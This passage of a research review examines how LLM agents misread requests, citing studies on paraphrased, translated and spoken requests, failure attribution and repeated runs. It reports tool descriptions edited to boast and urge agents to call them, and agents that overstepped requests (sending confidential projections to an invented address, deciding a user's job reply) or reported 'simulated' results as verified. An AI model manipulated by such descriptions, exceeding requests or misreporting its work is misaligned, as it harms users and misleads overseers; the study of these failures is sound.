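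Some of the errors depend on debatable assumptions about what the user wanted. One stored tactic for travel requests replaces a clearly stated ticket class with vague words that suggest more comfort. This arguably makes a complete request underspecified, although the method treats the intent as unchanged. In an example table for a bill-paying tool, the date 06/15/2025 is invalid because the tool expects 2025-06-15. Under the method's rule, the agent should refuse or warn, but most people would want it to convert the date and pay the bill.

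The individual failures are more persuasive than the totals. When asked to give a guest weekly access, which the lock did not support, an agent running on GPT-4o mini gave permanent access instead. When asked to let someone in "tomorrow", it gave them access for the whole day. The researchers also tried reworded tasks by hand on a commercial email assistant. When asked to reply to Sarah with confidential financial projections, the assistant sent them in a new message to an address it had made up.

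In another case, a user told a computer-operating agent to check and answer her unread emails. The agent replied to the email that was already open, telling the sender that she had decided to stay with her company. The paper describes her intent inconsistently, first explaining that she wanted the agent to start with the open email, then treating the reply to that email as the mistake. Either way, she had not asked the agent to decide whether she should keep her job.

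### Removing, complicating and cluttering the details

Errors in a tool call's arguments can come from the request, the tool's documentation or an earlier result. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered all three in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*. They first sorted argument errors into five categories, and some of their examples are misreadings of the request. In one, a user asks about the likely gender of someone named Alex from the United States, and the agent passes only the name, so the tool answers for Alexes in general. In another, a user wants to move into the tech industry, and the agent limits the job search to the United States though the user hasn't said where they live.

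The researchers collected 600 successful runs for each of four models as the standard. They then applied 15 kinds of change, reran the agents and compared the new arguments with the originals. For five of the changes, the table below gives the rate of "task deviation", where an argument departs from what the task needs.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
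| Last detail removed from the request | 58.8% | 50.5% | 55.2% | 44.3% |
| Details put in more complicated words | 27.3% | 28.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Similar but irrelevant details added | 20.7% | 19.5% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| Wrong data types in the tool's documentation | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |
| Field names in tool results put in a different style | 19.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The last row serves as a rough baseline. Changing the style of a field name in a tool's results is close to harmless, and it comes too late to affect the first call. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini still deviated in about a fifth of runs, probably because their arguments vary from run to run anyway. Compared with that baseline, adding irrelevant details barely changed the deviation rate for these two models, complicated wording raised it by about 8 percentage points, and removing a detail raised it by 30 to 40.

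Removing details from a request has the largest effect, but it takes away information the agent needs rather than just changing the wording. The run then counts as a failure if the agent can't restore the original value. The behaviour is still worrying, because the models tended to make up a value and continue. Some runs succeeded because the request still contained the detail in another form. For example, a request mentioning "Japanese language (ja)" loses no information when the code "ja" is removed. In other runs, the agent found a tool that could look up the missing information.

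Complicated wording changed the arguments much more than it changed the outcome. For GPT-4o mini, the paper's separate score for task accuracy was 85.5% with complicated wording and 84.8% with restyled field names. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores were 77.5% and 76.8%. Many of the different arguments must therefore have been about as good as the originals. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result for runs with identical inputs, where variation in arguments did not predict failure but variation in the choice of tools did.

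The "butterfly effect" of the title is harder to establish. More than half of the failed runs contained several kinds of error, and 72% of the transitions from an unrequested argument were to a deviation from the task. One error may have caused the other, but deviation was the most common error overall and usually came next after every kind of error except an invented argument name. For example, it also came next in 57% of transitions from a missing argument.

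### Requests in other languages

Translation changes the words of a request but is meant to keep its meaning. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) reports that tool-calling accuracy fell by 5 to 10% on average when the BFCL requests were in Arabic instead of English. The Arabic version relies mostly on machine translation with little human review, so translation errors may have caused some of the drop.

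Much of the performance loss in such tests may come from arguments written in the wrong language. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) examined cases in which the model chose the correct tool but filled in a wrong value. The most common error was a value in the wrong language, which made up 73.6% of these errors in the English tests and 82.7% in a specialised dataset called IslamicRAGTool. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is following format rules, not necessarily comprehension.

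Passing a value in the user's language is a mistake with some tools but not others. If a Spanish-speaking shopper asks to exchange her *zapatos azules*, an agent searching an English catalogue may find nothing unless it translates the words to "blue shoes". But a payment reference or a person's name should usually stay as the user wrote it.

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) separates these errors by scoring each call in stages. It checks whether the model chose the right tool, then whether it supplied every required argument, and then whether the text values are in the user's language. A final score requires the entire call to match the answer key. These separate scores are more informative than a single pass or fail. But the language check would penalise the agent that sensibly translated "zapatos azules" for an English catalogue, which is another form of the "Miami, FL" problem.

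### Spoken requests

Agents can mishear spoken requests. *BFCL Audio*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds noise, accents and stumbles to about 6,200 tasks. Noise lowered even the best system's performance by roughly 10%. The worst errors, such as misheard names and numbers, were easy to miss. For example, a voice assistant that hears "Boston" instead of "Austin" can book a valid flight to the wrong city.

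To isolate the effect of speech, *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) converted existing written tests into synthetic speech and kept the tools and correct answers unchanged. One of these tests, Confetti, has 313 requests that require a tool call, each of which the researchers converted into six voices. When the requests were spoken instead of written, scores fell by 2.6 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 1.8 for Qwen3-Omni. Confetti's scoring gives partial credit for text values that are close in meaning, so harmless spelling differences should affect scores less than in BFCL.

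The researchers also examined the cases where a model succeeded with text but failed with speech. Wrong argument values were the largest group of errors, at 40 to 57% depending on the model. Wrong decisions about whether or how to use tools made up 26 to 37%, and calls to the wrong tool only 6 to 16%. In most of these failures, the agent either understood the general task but got a detail wrong, or did not give the right kind of response.

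Speech probably didn't cause every failure on requests that models had handled correctly in text. Qwen3-Omni had 329 such failures among 1,878 recordings, or 17.5%, but its overall score fell by only 1.8 points. Part of the mismatch comes from the scoring, since the error analysis required an exact match with the correct call and the overall score didn't. Some requests probably also went from wrong in text to right in speech, as one would expect if the model's answers vary from run to run. Running the text version twice would show how many failures appear without any change to the request.

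Making the requests vague lowered scores much more than speaking them aloud. When LLMs rewrote the Confetti requests to be ambiguous, Qwen3-Omni's score on text fell from 62.2% to 37.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell from 75.9% to 61.0%. These drops include both misreadings and sensible requests for clarification, because the original tool call was still the correct answer and an agent that asked what the user meant would have been marked wrong.

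Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues (2026), in *Audio2Tool*, tested smaller, open models on about 30,000 spoken requests for cars, smart homes and wearable devices. The table compares Qwen 8B's results when it was given the correct text with its results when it was given a transcript from the speech-recognition system Whisper. The first number in each cell is how often it chose the right tool, and the second is how often the entire call matched the reference.

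| Example request | Correct text | Whisper transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Open the trunk" | 85.6% / 85.6% | 78.1% / 78.1% |
| "Set the temperature to 72" | 77.1% / 10.1% | 67.4% / 10.8% |
| "I'm freezing" | 26.8% / 12.6% | 17.6% / 8.2% |
| "Set an alarm for 7... wait, make it 8" | 75.2% / 46.8% | 61.8% / 34.5% |

Transcription lowered tool-choice accuracy by 7 to 14 points, so with a small model, speech input can affect which tool is called as well as its arguments. The second row is strange because only about 10% of calls were entirely correct, even for requests as simple as setting a temperature, and the correct text scored no better than the transcript. The same model scored 46.8% on requests where the speaker changes their mind, which should be harder. The cause is more likely a mismatch between the models' format and the reference format than an inability to copy a number.

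Agents chose the correct tool least often for indirect requests like "I'm freezing." An agent could easily misread these requests, but they also have several reasonable answers. A cold driver might welcome the heater, a heated seat or a closed window, and a test with one reference answer counts the other choices as errors.

### Changing the tools and leaving the request alone

Editing a tool's description can change which tool an agent chooses, even when the user's request stays the same. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. The edit added a claim that the tool was the most effective function for its purpose and an instruction to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than 7 to 1. Describing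 a tool as "actively maintained" gave it an advantage of about 4 to 1.

The order of the tools also mattered. When two copies of a tool had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders, so position does not explain the results for edited descriptions.

Because the two copies did the same thing, the agent's choice between them didn't harm the user. GPT-4.1 made a correct call about 80% of the time with or without the edit. The experiment doesn't show that a boastful description can make an agent choose a tool that does the wrong job. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) is designed to test this by adding near-copies that are plausible but wrong for the task. The description of one near-copy reveals that it returns out-of-date data,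 so an agent that calls it has failed to use information it was given.

The available tools can also affect whether a particular verb leads to a tool call. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* tested Qwen3-8B on 100 requests for each combination of two verbs and two tools. With a file-writing tool available, requests beginning "Write" always led to a call, while those beginning "Review" did so only 4% of the time. With a tool for submitting reviews, "Review" always led to a call and "Write" did so 34% of the time. This isn't a paraphrase test, because "Write" and "Review" mean different things, and the model was often right to respond to them differently.

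*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, translated some of the tool descriptions into Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese. On average, agents completed 68% of tasks on the first attempt with English descriptions, but only 55% in the most multilingual version. Most of the drop came with the first added language. These results are for whole tasks, so an overly strict answer key for individual calls is a less likely explanation for the drop than it is for the BFCL paraphrase results.

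### When the tool, the argument or only the score changes

When a paraphrase keeps every detail of a request, the evidence suggests that lower scores come mainly from how the answers are scored. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found large drops in score, but most of the errors they counted were values that the answer key didn't list, and few can have been calls to the wrong tool. Complicated wording and spoken requests more often change the arguments. The choice of tool changes most when the request only implies what the user wants, or when the available tools change.

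| Change | Main effect | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase with the same details | Mostly the score | Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor |
| More complicated wording | Arguments, with little effect on task accuracy | Xiong and colleagues |
| A missing detail | Arguments, often invented, with lower task accuracy | Xiong and colleagues |
| Another language | Mostly the language of the arguments, which may or may not matter to the tool | *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* |
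| Speech | Mostly arguments and whether to call a tool | Laskar and colleagues |
| Speech, with small models | The tool as well | Pahwa and colleagues |
| Similar tools added | The tool and the arguments | Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor |
| Edited or reordered tool descriptions | The tool, even though the request is the same | Faghih and colleagues |

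## Studies of failed runs and where the first error entered

Most experiments on wording test a single tool call, so they can't show how often a misread request ruins a whole run. In studies of failed runs, researchers collect runs that ended badly, read each trajectory from the request to the last step, and mark where it went wrong.

Barke and colleagues looked for the first unrecovered error in 170 failed runs. Annotators first marked every failure, including those the agent later repaired. Then, among the failures that led to the bad outcome, they chose the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. They spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each run. Long runs contained many failures. In 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and read files, the annotators found 295.

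### The origin and the decisive error

Some researchers look for the origin, which is the earliest error whose consequences reach the final failure. Others look for the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined that the run failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn the decisive error into a test. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. The error at *t* is decisive if

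*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with step *t* corrected) = 0

If several steps pass the test, the earliest one counts.

Suppose the shoe shop's agent begins by writing itself a note, "customer wants a return and a new pair", and issues the refund as its third call. The error starts in the note. Under a strict reading of Zhang's rule, the note is also the decisive error, because correcting either step would have saved the run and the note came first. But an annotator might easily skim past a line in a plan and choose the refund, because it lost the shopper her sale price and an exchange was still possible until then.

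The labels can also differ in the other direction. In one Magentic-One run, Zhang's annotators marked a failure that the coordinating agent later repaired by giving the job to another agent. Barke and colleagues marked a later step, where the system relied on a file path it had made up, because no agent corrected that error. Descriptions of the labels also vary. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the marked step as the earliest whose error ultimately causes the failure, which is close to the definition of an origin.

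Under either definition, the label is a judgement. Zhang's annotators read the logs and worked out what would probably have happened if the error had been corrected, without rerunning anything. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling it and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them.

### Early errors in coding agents

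*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of when errors occur in agent runs. It covers 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents do technical work by typing commands and a program checks the final result. The agents combined seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three kinds of surrounding software. All seven models are now well behind the best available.

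Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels. Two people then independently read each failed run in full and decided the final labels, discussing any disagreements. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for causes and at least 0.94 for timing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But both started from the same draft, which may have made them agree more often.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the runs had their decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed evidence of the failure by about step 16. "Past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover afterwards, since the researchers couldn't know whether it might have.

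Those medians make the chance to recover look longer than it usually was. Steps 7 and 12 are five apart, but within a single run the median gap was one step. In 39% of runs there was no gap at all, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps in which it could still have recovered. (A separate model that watched runs as they unfolded rarely raised the alarm in time.)

In one run, an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong folder and discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Although this very early error led to a long chain of valid-looking steps, the agent had understood the request. It knew the site belonged in the repository but was wrong about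 which folder it was working in.

Zhao and colleagues gave each decisive error one cause.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
| --- | --- |
| False premise: an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap: missing knowledge of a subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect: ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Capability limitation: a reasonable strategy, badly executed | 8.8% |
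| Environment blocker: an outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| Output misreading: misinterpreting a command's output | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal: continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Premature action: acting before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

No row gives the share of runs that failed because the agent misread its instructions. "Output misreading" covers misreadings of what a command printed. Specification neglect is closer, but an agent may understand a requirement at step 1 and forget it at step 15. False premises include assumptions about the task, which could be misreadings of the instructions, but the category also includes assumptions about the environment.

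If every case in both of those categories were a misread request, the share would be 45.6%. That is certainly too high, because the paper's example of a false premise is an agent that misread an error message. The agent saw "sudo: not found", which meant that a program for running commands as an administrator wasn't installed, but it decided that it lacked permission and built the shared folder somewhere else. The table is also compatible with almost no misread requests.

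### Wrong beliefs that survive a new plan

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for the origin of each failure instead of the decisive error. They studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 of them from Who&When. A separate instance of Claude read and annotated each run, and the researchers have no figures yet for how well its labels agree with those of people using the same instructions.

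They compared its origins with the decisive errors that Zhang's experts had marked. The origin and the decisive error were the same step in 40 of the 88 runs. The origin came earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on, like the note in the shoe shop. It came later in 11 runs, mostly because the team had repaired the error that the experts marked.

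In the Who&When runs, the median failure originated 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95 runs, 13 failures originated while the team was setting up the task, 24 while an agent was planning, and 34 while an agent was carrying out a step. The other 24 originated later in the cycle, for example when an agent interpreted a result or checked an answer.

Ten of those 13 were faulty handoffs, in which a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents meant to answer the real question never received it. All ten involved CaptainAgent, a system that assembles a new team for each question. These cases closely resemble a misread request, because every later step can be sensible and the team can still answer the wrong question. But the manager may have understood the question and written a bad brief. Some of the errors that originated in planning could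 also be misreadings, so ten is neither a firm count of misreadings nor an upper limit.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure, giving the team a chance to notice it. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, asked to verify some gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

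An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and teams responded to a difficulty in 34, usually by retrying or replanning. No response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old one, so the team repeated the same loop in a different form.

The shoe shop's agent could do the same. Suppose the shop doesn't refund sale items, so the call to `issue_refund` fails, and the agent makes a new plan and offers store credit. Store credit is still a way of completing a return, and the agent hasn't considered an exchange. To do that, it would have to take the failed refund as a reason to doubt that the shopper wanted a return. Going back to an earlier saved state often has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues judged that going back would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, which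 the team would have followed again.

The sample contains only failed runs, which makes it less surprising that every response failed. A run in which a new plan corrected the belief might well have succeeded and been left out. Zhao and colleagues also looked at 610 successful coding runs, 71% of which had recovered from at least one error. Clues that something was wrong appeared about as often in successful runs as in failed ones, but the agent responded to at least one clue in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

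None of Wang's runs has a live user. The Who&When questions come from two tests with fixed answers, so nobody could correct a misreading or supply a missing detail. The results therefore can't show how often an agent misreads a person it is talking with.

Wang and colleagues also accidentally found a fault in the dataset. In 26 of its 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter blocked the coordinator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Zhang's experts had blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25. Some of those agents had probably made real mistakes, but correcting them might not have stopped the filter from ending the run.

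### Asking a model to find the error

Reading runs by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the Who&When logs in 2025, their best method found the exact step where the error occurred in only 14.2% of runs. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.7% on the same dataset with the newer model GLM-5.2.

Their method maps which earlier steps each step takes information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the team answers at step 19 that five films appear in both. The right answer is six. The agent at step 16 misread the table, rather than the question, and left out *Demon Slayer*, which the table includes. The method correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the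 error.

Misread requests are harder to find this way, because a run can be consistent with its own wrong plan. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first works out how the task should go, using the request, the available tools, the agents' roles and the failed answer, and then looks at what the agents did. It found the exact error step in 46.0% of the Who&When runs by automatically assembled teams and 29.1% of those by Magentic-One. Working out the expected steps independently should help with a case like the shoe shop, where every call fits the plan. But this is done by another LLM reading the same request, which may misread it in the same way.

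The first error is harder to find in a long log. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, define the root cause as the first departure from a correct run. They tested models on 50 failed runs with a median log of 286,000 tokens and found that the models tended to settle on a plausible cause before reading enough of the log. Telling Claude Opus 4.8 to keep looking for unexamined evidence raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed causes and false alarms, from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. On short logs, where little was left to read, further prompting often turned a right answer into a wrong one.

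Automatic labelling may be particularly unreliable for misread requests. Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 a checklist of causes and asked it to label failed customer-service runs. It identified 5.6% of the cases in which the agent had misunderstood the user, and 61.1% when it also received a list of the rules the agent had broken. It never identified a case of missing information either way. These rates are rough because they come from only 6 runs with a misunderstanding and 13 with missing information, each labelled three times. They are still a reason for caution about Wang's results, which depend on a model's reading of each run.

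### How often annotators found a misread request

Barke's hand-made labels are the most useful for this question because they separate a misunderstood user from missing information.

| Failed runs | Number | User misunderstood | Information missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 0% | 19.0% |
| Web and file research (Magentic-One) | 44 | 9.1% | 0% |
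| Mixed runs from other datasets | 45 | 6.7% | 0% |

Overall, about 13 of the 170 runs (8%) failed because of a misunderstanding and 21 (12%) because of missing information. These shares differ widely between kinds of work, and in customer service the two causes together account for nearly half of the failures. Those were also the runs in which the agent talked to a customer, played by another LLM, and had to work out what the customer wanted during the conversation. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so the figures may not hold for current models.

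Barke's paper also defines this category inconsistently. Its checklist requires that the agent misunderstood the user, but one sentence says the agent understood the intent and formed the wrong plan. That sentence is probably a slip, but in some of the 13 runs the agent may have understood the request and planned badly.

Tang and colleagues' 26.95% for coding sessions includes wrong guesses about missing details, so it is fairer to compare it with Barke's two categories combined (20% overall and 49% in customer service) than with the 8%. The comparison is still inexact because Tang's figure is a share of developers' objections, while Barke's is a share of failed runs.

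Percentages from MAST, a list by Cemri and colleagues of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, are easier to misuse. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts MAST's largest category, "specification issues", at 41.77%. That category covers more than misread requests, so the figure can't be used as their share. Its modes in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which uses MAST as a checklist, include repeating finished steps and not noticing when to stop.

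MAST has no separate failure mode for misunderstanding the user. The closest modes are disobeying the task specification, failing to ask for clarification, and drifting away from the task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares of 11.8%, 6.8% and 7.4% for these in its own runs. The shares also depend on which version of MAST a paper uses, which is why *Maat* (2026) omits figures for individual modes.

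A MAST label describes how a run failed but may reveal little about how the failure began. Wang and colleagues applied the labels to their 95 runs and found that 49 had disobeyed the task specification. Of these, 23 began with a wrong decision, 15 with an invented fact and only 5 with a faulty handoff.

Some studies count single actions instead of whole runs. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports. In the five systems whose plans they could see, 0.4 to 3.9% of planned actions departed from the user's intent or misinterpreted it. The agents more often overlooked restrictions, such as "full-time" in a job search, neglecting 4 to 28% of them.

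These rates can't be compared with Barke's. If an agent misreads the request in the first of 50 actions and then acts consistently with that misreading, only 2% of its actions might count as misreadings, but that one misreading could explain the entire failure. Zhan and colleagues also chose questions that other agents had already struggled with and added some with no answer, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors.

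Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In 3,211 failed debates, misreading the question was one of the easier errors to correct. They found what they call "persistent wrong framing" in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of a sample of 500 successful ones. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will usually give a wrong answer.

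Their broader category, errors in reasoning or in understanding the task, was equally common in both groups, at 35%, so having such an error at some point did not distinguish failed debates from successful ones. Correction may be harder in a tool chain, because an agent working alone has no other agent to point out that it misread the question, and it may take actions such as issuing refunds before the error is caught.

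### From an early error to a misread user

An "early" error in these studies often comes well after the agent has read the request, so we can't conclude from the timing results that agents usually fail because they misunderstand the user at the start. An agent whose decisive error comes at step 7 has already taken six steps and seen their results. In a Magentic-One run of typical length, 33 steps, Wang's median origin would fall at about step 6. A misreading may show up only when the agent reaches the part of the task it misunderstood, but by then it could have got many other things wrong.

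Choosing the earliest error also makes the result look early. If *k* independent errors fall at random points in a run, the median position of the first is

1 − 0.5^(1/*k*)

That gives 0.50 for one error, 0.29 for two, 0.21 for three and 0.16 for four. Wang's figure of 0.18 is therefore about what three or four randomly placed errors would produce. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in only about a third of their runs. But an early first error is weaker evidence than it appears that agents are especially likely to go wrong at the start.

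The early errors that researchers describe in detail are often something other than a misread request. Zhan and colleagues found that in research agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. These chains of errors often began with an invented fact. Agents can also misread a question late in a run. In Pitre's debates, they did so about 1.4 times as often as expected after the group had begun switching back and forth between answers. Some runs may also go wrong gradually, with no single step that caused the failure.

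Zhao's dataset provides good evidence that decisive errors come early in failed coding runs, but it doesn't count misread requests. Its labels are public, so someone could check how many errors in the first few steps were false premises about the task. Wang's ten faulty handoffs are better evidence that a task can go wrong before work begins, though a managing agent introduced the error while passing on a question that no live user had asked. Barke's 39 customer-service failures are the strongest evidence that agents misread users. The agent misunderstood the customer in six of them and lacked information in 13.

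A run might still have failed even if the agents had read the request correctly at the first step. In 34 of Wang's 95 runs, a second, independent fault also contributed to the final failure. In eight of those 34, the second fault was in the surrounding software and would have remained however well the agents understood the question.

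## Repeated runs of the same request

Successful runs contain early errors too, so finding one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. A fairer test is to run the same model on the same request several times and compare the runs that succeed with those that fail. LLMs generate text partly at random, so the runs take different routes. The model's ability and the task's difficulty stay the same, so any difference in outcome must come from something that happened during the runs.

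### Three runs of every task

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) applied this design to published runs from Toolathlon, a test with 604 tools from 32 applications, including Gmail and Notion. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times. A typical task takes about 20 turns of tool calls, and a program checks the result.

| Outcome of the three runs | Model-task pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
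| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |
| All failed | 1,485 | 65.0% |

Lee studied the mixed pairs and had enough data to analyse 488 of them. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If *T* is the set of tools a run used and *C* is the set on the list, the run's score is

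overlap = |*T* ∩ *C*| / |*T* ∪ *C*|

or the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either.

Suppose most successful runs of the shoe exchange use `find_order`, `search_item` and `create_exchange`. The agent that misread the request used five tools, including two of these. The two sets contain six different tools, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. A run that used exactly the three listed tools would score 1.

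On average, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that this modest difference corresponds to about 5 percentage points in success rate. The difference appeared surprisingly late.

| Share of the run completed | Successful runs' lead in overlap |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | +0.011 |
| 50% | +0.012 |
| 75% | +0.015 |
| 100% | +0.039 |

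The first three figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last figure is below 0.060, probably because this analysis used 454 pairs and left out very short runs. The first tool call didn't predict the outcome either. When the three runs began with different tools, the runs with a less common first choice succeeded 51.3% of the time, about what chance would give. After a call to an unlisted tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unlisted tool than it was after a call to a listed one.

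Lee concludes that these runs failed through gradual drift, in which each departure from the usual tools makes another more likely. Lee argues that if a single early mistake had caused the failures, the gap would have been large from the first calls.

The evidence for gradual drift is weaker than this suggests. The gap was almost the same at 50% and 75% of the run, and was statistically significant only at 75%, and then narrowly. Most of the gap opened in the last quarter, where failure itself may partly explain it, since a run that has gone wrong may never reach the tools that finish the job. The streaks of unlisted calls could also come from single decisions, since an agent that decides once to read ten web pages may call the same unlisted tool ten times. The tendency was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7).

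Lee's example, a task to create a GitHub milestone, looks more like a single wrong choice. In one run, the model GLM-4.6 fetched the data, wrote a file and finished in six steps. Another run began the same way but switched to a different fetching tool at step 6. It then made 32 more calls to unlisted tools and never wrote the file.

Lee also acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could cause both the low overlap and the failure. For example, an agent that misreads an exchange request as a return in one run out of three will use different tools in that run and fail.

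### The estimated gain from restarting

Lee estimates that if a monitor checked each run three-quarters of the way through and restarted the third of runs with the lowest overlap, success among the restarted runs would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%.

This figure comes from a statistical model, not from restarting runs. The model assumes every restarted run reaches the overlap of successful runs on the same task, but a restarted agent could drift again. About 49% of all runs in the mixed pairs succeeded, so an ordinary restart should bring the flagged runs to roughly that success rate, which would give half the estimated gain. The monitor would also need a list of tools from earlier successful runs, which doesn't exist for a new request.

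### Misreadings that recur in every run

The mixed pairs account for only about 15% of the failed runs in Lee's data. The rest come from pairs that failed all three times, which Lee attributes to a lack of ability. But a request that the agent misreads every time would also fail every time, so the design can't distinguish repeated misreading from a lack of ability. Lee did not test for misreading.

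To see which misreadings the mixed pairs would include, suppose an agent succeeds whenever it reads a request correctly and fails whenever it doesn't.

| Chance of a misreading in each run | All three succeed | Mixed | All three fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 86% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 27% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The mixed pairs would therefore include many misreadings that come and go, but few of those that a particular wording produces almost every time.

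There is some direct evidence of recurring misreadings. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports in open-source software, five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but on 19 tasks all five fixes were wrong. Those tasks accounted for 68% of its failures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, all five fixes were wrong on 7 tasks.

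In one of them, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting a certain kind of data. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude kept it and added a warning that it would change in future. Claude did this in all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps each time, and GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps. It was a reasonable guess, because software projects often warn users before changing something.

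Mehta takes the similarity of the wrong fixes as evidence that such misreadings are common. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's wrong fixes for the same task had an average text overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different tasks. This difference is weak evidence of misreading, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same file. The Astropy case is good evidence that a misreading can recur, but the 19 tasks are not a count of misreadings, since a task that is too hard will also fail five times in a row.

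Asking the agents to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing barely changed their success rates. GPT-5's rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%. A model that has misunderstood a bug report can write down its misunderstanding and then act on it.

Mehta found something similar in an earlier study of question answering, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several articles. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% came on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions and usually reached a wrong answer, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. A majority vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points. About 30% of the consistently wrong results on the hardest questions were only differences in spelling, such as "Pasek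 and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

The share of tasks with mixed outcomes varies greatly between tests. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 coding scenarios. The model always passed 15 of them, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16, or half. Lee's 22.5% is therefore specific to Toolathlon and the models tested on it.

### The same tool with a different target

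Lee's measure is also limited by its design because it uses the names of tools but not their arguments. An agent that exchanges the shoes for a British 9 instead of an American 9, or exchanges the wrong pair, still calls `find_order`, `search_item` and `create_exchange` and scores a perfect 1.

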